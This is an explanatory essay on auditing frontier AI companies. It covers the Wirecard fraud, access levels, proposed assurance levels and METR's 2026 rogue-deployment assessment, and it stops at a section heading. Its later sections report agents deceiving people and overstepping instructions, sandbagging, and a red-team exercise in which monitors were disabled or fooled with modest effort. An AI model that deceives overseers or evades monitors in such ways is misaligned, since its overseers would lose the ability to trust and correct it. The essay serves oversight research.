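# Auditing frontier AI companies and governments: what audits can verify and where they fail

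## What an audit is and why it is proposed as a means of containment

In an audit, an outsider tests an organisation's claims or conduct against evidence and a standard, then reports a conclusion. Accountants have audited company books for well over a century, and inspectors do comparable work on aircraft, food and nuclear material. In the 2020s, researchers and some heads of AI companies began to propose audits of the developers of advanced artificial intelligence and of the governments that build or use it. The aim is containment, which means keeping a powerful technology's spread and harms within limits that society can enforce.

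The word "containment" became common in AI largely through Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and *The Coming Wave* (2023), his book with the writer Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt that his publisher put online, defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies". He wants it because, he argues, inventors lose control of their inventions early. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, but most people wanted to play music on it. Such surprises can do more harm when the technology is more powerful. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he gives the airliner as a case where containment worked, crediting "an extremely strict licensing regime" for the safety of modern aircraft.

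The book ends with ten steps toward containment. Technical safety research comes first and audits second, ahead of choke points in the chip supply, government regulation and treaties. *AI's Wave* (Mitcham and Fuchs, 2024), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the book's reason for audits, which is that safety measures are unlikely to do much good unless someone can check "that they are working as intended". Most of the later steps also depend on audits, because a licence's conditions or a treaty's limits constrain nobody unless someone can find out whether the parties comply.

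Suleyman's description of what auditors should examine has changed over time. Wiblin's interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), lists "capability audits" among the ten steps. But when Wiblin asked which commitments the law should impose on AI companies, Suleyman put "scale audits" first, meaning checks on the size of a company's latest model. In September 2026 he returned to capabilities, telling Herrera (2026) in the Fortune interview *Microsoft AI chief* that coordination between the leading companies would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. By then he headed one of the companies that such a scheme would cover. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, Microsoft's own new code of conduct for AI provides for independent checks and for thresholds on the computing power used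 in training. In the Fortune interview, Suleyman also uses "containment" in a much narrower sense, to mean restricting what a single AI system can do on its own and keeping it inside its intended environment. An auditor might well check for that too, but it is a property of one system, whereas the book is about the spread of a technology.

Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the ten steps "deeply naive", though they don't object to auditing itself. They doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development elsewhere, and they point out that the "we" who would do the containing does not exist. Suleyman concedes this and proposes to build that "we". Their doubt about detection applies to audits more than to most of the other steps, because the purpose of audits is to detect.

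### The parts of an audit

Suppose an AI developer states that it tests every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it to customers. An audit of that statement needs six things. The statement is the *claim*. A *standard* defines how much testing is enough, and may come from law, industry practice or the company's own published policy. Without one, an auditor can confirm little more than that some tests took place. The *evidence* might be test logs, the model, internal messages or interviews with staff. The *auditor* must be competent to assess this evidence and independent enough to report the findings, and independence is harder to maintain when the company pays for the audit. The *conclusion* is the auditor's judgment of how far the evidence supports the claim, and for what period. The audit also needs *someone able to act* on a bad conclusion, such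 as a regulator, a board, an insurer or a large customer.

An audit can fail at any one of these points while looking fine at the other five. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty researchers, several from organisations that already assess AI companies, discusses some of these weak points. It calls for meaningful standards, strong incentives to comply with them, and rules that stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. It also warns that a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. It therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions lapse.

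Auditing is easily confused with evaluation and verification. In AI, an *evaluation* is a test of what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a flaw in software or whether it refuses a dangerous request. An audit may use evaluations as evidence, but a company can pass every one and still deserve to do badly in the audit, for instance if it ignores the test results or if thieves could easily copy the model. *Verification* means establishing whether a party keeps to a rule, including when that party may be cheating. Brundage and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, for confirming that a specific claim is true (their example is a figure for training compute, the processing power used to make a model). An auditor who assumes that any mistakes are honest can work from the company's own records, but one who allows for cheating has to ask where those records came from.

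Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for having outsiders audit AI developers. First, developers don't fully understand the risks of what they build, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, developers have a conflict of interest, since the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that wants to release it. They add that outsiders can learn only a limited amount from the public product, because some systems are never released and companies have legitimate reasons to keep certain details secret, such as how a model might help someone make a weapon.

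### Wirecard and the missing cash

Financial audit is the oldest and best-organised kind of audit, but it can still fail to verify something as simple as a bank balance. Wirecard was a German payments company listed in the country's main share index. It collapsed in June 2020 after announcing that €1.9 billion in cash, supposedly in accounts in Asia, probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its books for a decade.

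*EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes how EY checked Wirecard's claim to hold up to €1 billion through a trustee at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Between 2016 and 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, and did not ask OCBC to confirm the claim. According to a person briefed on the details, OCBC had no banking relationship with Wirecard, so a truthful answer from the bank would have exposed the discrepancy. Wirecard said that the money moved in late 2019 to banks in the Philippines, where the €1.9 billion was supposedly held. KPMG, another firm, carried out a special audit but failed to obtain original documents from the banks. In June 2020, the Philippine banks told EY that the paperwork it had seen was spurious.

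EY had come across the truth four years earlier. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), again from the Financial Times, reports that the auditor wrote to the trustee in spring 2016 to confirm balances of about €150 million. The trustee replied in writing that it held no money for Wirecard. EY then asked Wirecard itself to explain. Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the trustee had only meant "direct cash" as opposed to "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. It arrived the same day. A Wirecard executive told the court in Munich that, for later years, he forged bank statements and confirmations himself and had the trustee pass them on to EY.

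EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, which it said obliged it to rely on the trustee, and has argued that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud". The second point has some merit. When the Italian food company Parmalat fell in 2003, its auditors had sent out requests for confirmation, but Parmalat had supplied the address, which belonged to one of its own lawyers (Fortune, 2020). Writing to the bank helps only if the auditor finds the bank's address independently. Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting, described the requirement to the Financial Times as "full control over the delivery of account confirmation". EY did not have that control, and in 2016 it referred an unresolved contradiction back to the company it was auditing.

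Those who could act did so late. In March 2023 Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities, which include listed companies. The fine was about a twentieth of the nearly €10 million EY had earned from auditing Wirecard, though the ban probably hurt more. Investors are still trying to recover their losses. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports that Germany's highest civil court has kept claims against EY out of the investors' collective case, though investors may still sue EY separately for breach of audit duties. Wirecard's former chief executive denies having known of the fraud, and dpa-AFX's *Terminprobleme* (2026) reports that the criminal verdict is not expected until 2027.

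Wirecard's false balance was a failure of *correctness*, meaning that something the company declared was untrue. Auditors also have to check *completeness*, which is whether the company declared everything it should have. The terms come from nuclear inspection, where inspectors compare a state's list of its nuclear material with what is there and also look for material missing from the list. Completeness is usually harder to check, because an auditor can follow up a false entry, for example by writing to the bank it names, but has no such lead for an omission. If an AI developer truthfully describes five models but doesn't mention a sixth that only its own staff use, even a careful examination of the five will find nothing wrong. The auditor needs evidence of the sixth from another source. Brundage and colleagues ask for access to records of how a company allocates its compute and for interviews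 with staff. Both could help here, since a large training run uses many chips whether or not anyone declares it.

### Three kinds of access to a model

In an AI audit, part of the evidence is the model itself, and how much an auditor can learn from it depends on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor enters inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. *Grey-box* access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have produced. *White-box* access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), the signals inside the network as it runs, and the ability to train it further.

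More access gives auditors more techniques. Black-box auditors can run standard tests and try by hand to provoke bad behaviour, but there are too many possible inputs to cover, so they have to guess where to look. They also cannot tell whether a harmless answer comes from a harmless model or from a dangerous one behind a filter that somebody will eventually get past. And a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's internals to compute inputs likely to make it fail, study what causes a failure, and train the model a little further to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability.

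Casper and colleagues add a category called *outside-the-box* access, which covers information beyond the model itself, such as source code, training data, documentation, and the results of the company's internal tests. For the completeness problem, this is probably more useful than access to the weights, because examining one model doesn't reveal whether another exists.

Developers have argued for giving auditors less access. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Such black-box testing also has independent defenders. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum every auditor should get, because it yields concrete evidence about the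 specific system under audit, works for any type of model and is easy to repeat. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the same system the public uses and that system behaves the same under test as in use.

Deeper access could lead to leaks, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues therefore propose *de facto white-box* access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. They would combine it with secure rooms and with confidentiality terms like those that auditors in other industries already accept. The drawback is that the auditor works on equipment the auditee controls, and the Wirecard case is a reason to be cautious about that.

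### What a clean report is worth

Auditors rarely read everything. They take a sample, and a little probability shows what a sample can do. Suppose a share *f* of the records breaks the rule, and the auditor draws *n* of them at random from a large archive. Each draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one bad record is

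1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are bad, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 298 has a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are bad, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The size of the archive hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sampling is attractive because an auditor can therefore check an archive of millions of records by examining a few hundred.

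The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record on reading it and draws the sample from all the records. If half the bad records look compliant, *f* is in effect 0.5%, and the sample has to grow to about 600. If a company has 10,000 records, of which 100 are bad, and hands over only the other 9,900, the auditor has no chance of finding a violation, even by reading every page.

So how much should a clean report reassure anyone? Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the auditee is breaking the rule, and *d* the chance that the audit catches a violation if there is one. To keep things simple, assume that the auditor never accuses the innocent. Clean reports then go to violators who slip through, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and to everyone who complies, with probability 1 − *p*. Together that makes 1 − *pd*, and the chance that an auditee with a clean report is nonetheless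 in violation is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If we initially put the chance of a violation at 20%, a clean report from an audit that detects half of all violations lowers it to 11%. If the audit detects 90% of violations, a clean report lowers it to 2.4%. If the audit detects none, the chance stays at 20%, however long the report is.

Combining the two formulas shows how much hidden records weaken an audit. A sample of 298 records catches a 1% violation with probability 0.95, so a clean report would lower the probability of a violation from 20% to 1.2%. But if there is an even chance that a violator has removed the bad records beforehand, *d* is only about 0.48, and a clean report leaves the probability at almost 12%. A larger sample barely helps, because even an auditor who read every available record would catch only half of the violators, and the probability after a clean report would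 still be 11%. Past a certain point, effort is better spent on checking whether the archive is complete.

Repeated clean audits can mislead in a similar way. Ten independent audits, each with an even chance of catching an ongoing fraud, would reduce a 20% suspicion of fraud to about one in 4,000 if all of them came back clean. EY's ten years of clean opinions were much weaker evidence because the audits weren't independent. An audit that relies on the same trustee's word each year has the same blind spot each year, so the later opinions added little to the earlier ones. Financial auditors can at least use a long record of failures to guess at *d*. For audits of AI companies, *d* is mostly guesswork so far because the practice is young and, according to Brundage and colleagues, its standards are nascent.

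### Audit as ritual

The best-known sceptic of auditing is Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) is about Britain, where auditing had spread since the 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of internal controls rather than the work itself. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable, which means producing the sort of paperwork that auditors know how to check. The audit provides comfort, but it is hard to tell whether anything has become safer or better. Even scandals don't resolve this doubt, because people usually respond to a failed audit by calling for more auditing.

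Writers on AI have since adopted the term "audit washing", modeled on "greenwashing". Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warned that a badly specified audit can give a company cover for practices it should change. Brundage and colleagues, who support frontier AI auditing, share this fear and list "a checkbox exercise" among the things it could become. They note that developers can already influence the timing and scope of outside assessments, and whether anyone gets to read them.

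Even a weak audit can deter violations. Someone considering a violation compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, *d*. If *d* is only 0.25, the expected penalty still exceeds the gain as long as the penalty is more than four times the gain. The size of the fine in the Wirecard case suggests that penalties may not be that large, and better auditing alone wouldn't fix that.

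A weak audit can also produce useful information. EY's 2016 letter was a routine request that received a true answer. According to the executive who later confessed, that answer "caused a lot of action" inside Wirecard, because it risked exposing the fraud. EY did not pursue the matter, but the correspondence survived, and prosecutors read from it in court seven years later. Without an audit, EY would not have sent the letter. Power's critique doesn't quite apply here, and I think the only fair point in his defense is that nobody should have to wait seven years for the benefit.

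A weak audit does damage when readers mistake it for a strong one. Suppose an audit catches one violation in ten, but its readers believe it catches nine. If they initially put the chance of a violation at 20%, a clean report will lead them to lower it to 2.4%, when they should lower it only to 18%. Auditors can narrow that gap, even if they catch no more violations, by stating plainly what access they were given and what they had to take on trust. Casper and colleagues ask for this disclosure, and Brundage and colleagues build it into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

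## A proposal for four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels are the main proposal of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which 48 researchers published in January 2026. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI, and the paper coincided with the launch of his non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI wants other organisations to do most of the auditing, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits of its own. Some of the authors have a stake in the outcome. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the authors work. The company has proposed a standard that would let insurers take audits into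 account, which Brundage and his colleagues want them to do.

### Why audit the whole company

Most outside assessments so far have looked at one model or product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can lead an auditor to a wrong conclusion about the rest. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen.

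*Portfolio blindness* means judging a company by its most visible system. A developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions, previews for business partners, versions tuned for a single customer, and internal tools that may have wider permissions than anything on sale. Suppose an auditor confirms that the public chatbot refuses to help with break-ins, while the company's engineers use an unfiltered version that can run programs on its servers. The finding is true, but the unfiltered version poses the larger risk. Taylor (2026) recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations during testing. An audit that covered only how products behave for customers would have missed those tests.

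*Configuration drift* happens when a system changes after the audit but its model does not. Besides the model, an AI product includes standing instructions, filters, search tools and memory. If an auditor tests an assistant that cannot browse the web, and a month later the company connects it to the web and loosens a filter, the audit no longer describes the product.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with pieces of the same task in several others. Software that lets a model take long series of actions can combine harmless steps into a harmful result. Conversely, testing a model alone can overstate the danger, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

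The remaining error is to mistake strong product security for strong security in general. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but keep its model weights on a poorly defended internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

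To avoid these errors, auditors under the proposal would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions together. Knowing who wrote a document and what they stood to gain from it helps the auditor decide how far to believe it.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, explains that test results become less reliable as evaluators move from a model to a system and then to several interacting systems. "It's a mess," she said. Testing one model is too narrow to answer the right question, but examining the whole company may produce less precise findings. Brundage and colleagues have no established method for combining the findings into a single judgment, and they call for research on one.

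### From AAL-1 to AAL-4

No auditor can check everything, so every audit takes something on trust. The four levels grade audits by how much they take on trust. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, whether or not it is favorable to the company. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
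|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Black-box access to versions of one system, plus some internal data; written statements from the company | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; compute and decision records; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice |
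| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to provoke failures; document review | Repeats of the company's own tests; longer attacks; a check that customers use the audited model | Constant automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the chips, including destructive ones; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the audit's own tools |
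| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Sabotage of the monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampering in the chip supply chain | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
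| **Takes on trust** | Most of what the company states | That the sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has found a way to cheat unknown to the designers |

An AAL-1 audit covers a single system. The auditor can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers, and can read the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate text it writes before answering. For most other facts about the company, the auditor relies on what its staff provide. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The authors admit that some professions would not call this an audit, but they include it because it is better than having companies assess themselves.

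At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. If the company reports results from its own safety tests, the auditor repeats a sample of those tests. The auditor also compares the checklists for a model's release with what staff say happened, and examines the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Finally, the auditor looks for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. An auditor can catch a good deal of sloppiness this way. But AAL-2 assumes that nobody is actively lying, which was not true at Wirecard, where an executive forged bank confirmations.

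Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 aim to catch deliberate concealment, so cheats are likely to make up a larger share of the violators who pass a lower-level audit than of violators overall. Suppose that 20 companies break a rule, 15 through carelessness and 5 on purpose, and that an AAL-2 audit catches 80% of the careless ones but only 5% of the cheats. Then 3 careless companies and nearly 5 cheats still get clean reports, which means cheats are a quarter of all violators but about 60% of those who pass. These percentages are invented, but the cheats' share rises whenever an audit catches careless violations more easily than deliberate ones.

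An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and may look into anything. If the company withholds something without good reason, the auditor should count that against the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. For such a party they propose AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade" because the idea comes from arms control. They think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

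In January 2026 the authors considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet. One reason is that some of the most consequential acts leave little trace, such as disabling a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Audit conclusions also go out of date quickly, so the higher levels need continuous monitoring.

Another obstacle is that the information auditors most need is often what the company most wants to keep secret. Cryptography might help. A company can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about the model. Researchers are working on such proofs for properties like privacy and fairness, but the proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software from the group OpenMined that protects both sides' secrets during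 an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in production.

The AI itself might also cheat. The authors expected it to take at least a few months before AI systems could make very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. Those months have now passed, and the techniques for ruling out such deception belong to the levels that nobody could yet carry out in January.

For the near term, the authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 for the leading ones. Audits at these levels would therefore miss a company that lies carefully. The authors acknowledge this, but a customer who reads "moderate assurance" on a report may not realise it.

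### Checking for an undisclosed training run

Suppose a company promises that it has disclosed every training run above 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California, New York and Illinois all use this amount of compute to define a frontier model.

An AAL-1 auditor asks the company about its training and gets a written assurance. The auditor can test the models the company has supplied but cannot look for others, and so can honestly report only that the company gave the assurance.

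An AAL-2 auditor also receives records of how the company allocated its chips, and can do some arithmetic with them. Let *C* be the number of operations the chips could have performed in a given period, and *A* the number that the auditor has traced to known work. A hidden run during that period can have used at most *C* − *A* operations. If *T* is the threshold, the company's promise holds as long as

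*C* − *A* < *T*

A fixed threshold becomes harder to check as companies buy more hardware. For a company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, *C* is about 1.3 × 10^27 over a year, and a run of 10^26 operations would need about 8% of that. An auditor who has traced 95% of the year's compute can rule out such a run, because the remaining 5% is too little. A company with a million of these chips could complete the same run in about three days, using only 0.8% of its annual compute. The auditor would then have to trace more than 99.2%, and idle chips and crashed jobs could easily account for a larger gap than that.

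The sum also depends on the company reporting its inputs honestly. *C* is too low if the company leaves some chips off its list, and *A* is too high if it labels a secret run as something else. An AAL-2 auditor works from the company's own records and a sample of its logs, which might expose a careless omission but not a well-concealed one. Brundage and colleagues therefore list undisclosed training runs among the things that AAL-2 cannot detect.

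At AAL-3, the auditor tracks compute use systematically. The logs carry cryptographic evidence of their origin, which makes them hard to falsify, and automated systems monitor chip activity. "Proof of training" techniques, still at the research stage, would help show what large amounts of compute were used for. With these measures, the auditor could conclude from the accounts that no undisclosed run exceeded the threshold. That would make *A* much more trustworthy, but the conclusion assumes that the monitoring works and the chips are genuine.

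AAL-4 auditors test those assumptions too. They take sample chips apart to look for tampering, visit data centres unannounced and hire people to try to fool the monitoring. They also offer rewards to employees who reveal unrecorded chips. For checking *C*, these rewards may be more useful than the cryptography, since monitoring only covers chips that somebody has connected to it. The remaining doubt is about cheating methods that nobody has thought of yet.

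### Cost and timetable

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as loose and very uncertain. The last one looks low for a scheme with several independent teams, constant monitoring and the destruction of sample chips. For comparison, EY earned nearly €10 million from auditing Wirecard. Automation might reduce costs, although auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power for their tests. Brundage and colleagues also worry that only responsible companies might take part, bearing the expense while the riskiest ones avoid it.

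AAL-1 was already possible when the paper was written, and the authors count a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon.

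The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and it is unclear whether any audit has reached that level. The forecast came with conditions that seem not to have been met. In late September 2026, NPR reported that outside evaluators still had no uniform set of rules. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and in the same month the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued for creating a body to accredit them. A company may have given an auditor the access AAL-2 requires for the required months, but the auditor would have struggled to meet the requirements for accreditation and standard methods.

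Early 2027 seems an optimistic date for AAL-3. Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote in August 2026 that the capacity to check AI systems was not keeping up with their capabilities.

### Finding enough auditors

Auditing an AI company takes experts in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes in fields such as biological weapons. Many of the people who know frontier AI best have worked for the companies they would audit and own shares in them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees usually can't sell such shares for some time, and that many assessment organisations are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

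Even so, demand for audits is growing. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. In September, six companies signed a voluntary plan with the White House that includes independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract parts of it to accounting firms, security testers or specialist laboratories. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company. Other members of the team could own shares if they disclosed them, and recent employees of the company could do narrow technical tasks. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels of skill. To find more auditors quickly, the proposal would train academics, including graduate students,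 who already have many of the technical skills. It would also give carefully limited legal protection to auditors who act in good faith, because a small audit firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear that a developer would sue over an unfavourable report.

Some of this would help, but subcontracting mostly spreads the existing experts more widely, and it lets a well-known firm put its name to technical work it cannot judge. The authors foresee that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Academics would be new recruits, but many graduate students in AI will later want jobs at the companies they audit, and audits at AAL-2 or above would give them access to those companies' secrets.

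The small number of clients also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A specialist firm with six equally large AI clients would get about 17% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits. The paper suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other lines of business. A higher limit would make the rule easier to satisfy but would not make the auditor more independent.

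### What to audit against

An auditor can apply AAL-4 methods and still learn little about safety if the company has promised very little. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for the European Union's regulator. Since August 2026 the regulator has been able to demand documents and run its own tests, but AI companies still partly decide what counts as "frontier" and as safe, and they decide when they have tested enough. The paper proposes a public classification of such decisions that would require companies to disclose what they chose while leaving them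 free to choose.

For now, the authors would have auditors judge each company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They point to AEF-1, a first standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. It covers how evaluators should work, including what they must disclose about their access and conflicts of interest, but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. The authors mention a proposal for governments to set the maximum risk in certain areas and for private bodies to work out how to stay below it, but they don't commit to it. The lack of a standard for acceptable risk is the largest gap in the scheme. A company with a vague policy would find it easier to earn a clean report than one with a demanding policy, and both reports would show the same assurance level.

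With detailed standards, the opposite danger is that companies do only what is on the list. The proposal cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people start aiming for it. Official standards also often take years to change, while AI can change within months. The proposal would therefore fix the goals and let the methods vary. Auditors would choose their own tests, keep them secret from the company and widen an inquiry if they found something suspicious. But this freedom makes audits harder to compare, and companies may look for the auditor with the least demanding methods.

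To keep auditors honest, the proposal includes an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The body would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match.

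A repeat audit by a second auditor would also be useful for the assurance levels, which could easily turn into a checklist. Months on site, interviews in several departments and a folder of decision records are all easy to count, and Michael Power complained that organisations learn to produce whatever auditors count. A repeat audit is harder to prepare for in this way because the second auditor may ask different questions, but it roughly doubles the demand for auditors.

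## METR's assessments inside AI companies

METR is a non-profit whose review of an Anthropic risk report was an early AAL-1 audit, according to Brundage and colleagues. In 2026 it examined AI companies much more closely. It assessed four of them at once in the spring, and in August it investigated how AI agents run by one of the four, OpenAI, came to attack another company. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, but according to its *Featured Research*, companies give it free use of their models.

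### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. It examines whether the agents these companies use internally could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. This could happen at a company that has released nothing for months, so METR assessed whole companies and designed the assessment so that it could be repeated at regular intervals.

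Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. Each company also answered questions about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before its planned release but had no right to approve it. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right.

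METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

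How much to trust this depends on which parts METR saw for itself.

| | What METR tested or observed | What the companies told METR |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Results on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure | How staff use AI agents |
| **Motive** | Cheating by agents in METR's own tasks | Incidents reported privately; how the companies train their models |
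| **Opportunity** | How well models do without written reasoning; how misleading that reasoning can be; an exercise inside Anthropic | How the models are built; whether training shaped their reasoning to look legible; how monitoring works |

The evidence on means is the strongest because METR ran the tests itself. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were noticeably worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. That second finding is only as reliable as the companies' private incident reports, which include only what a company has noticed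 and is willing to share.

METR relied on the companies most when assessing opportunity. It argued that monitoring is likely to work because today's best models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read that reasoning to see what they are doing. METR checked part of this argument by testing models with the written reasoning switched off. It also relied on the companies' descriptions of how they build their models, and on their statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. An outsider would find those statements very hard to check.

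METR tested monitoring from the inside at only one company, Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a researcher spent three weeks there pretending to be a malicious version of Claude, the company's AI model, and trying to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but he planned this in notes that the monitors could not read. Monitors can read a model's reasoning, and with similar access to his notes they would have caught him almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. A member of Anthropic's staff suggested the exercise. METR says it would like to do something similar elsewhere, which suggests that its view of monitoring at the other three companies relies more on their own descriptions.

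### Redactions and silent exits

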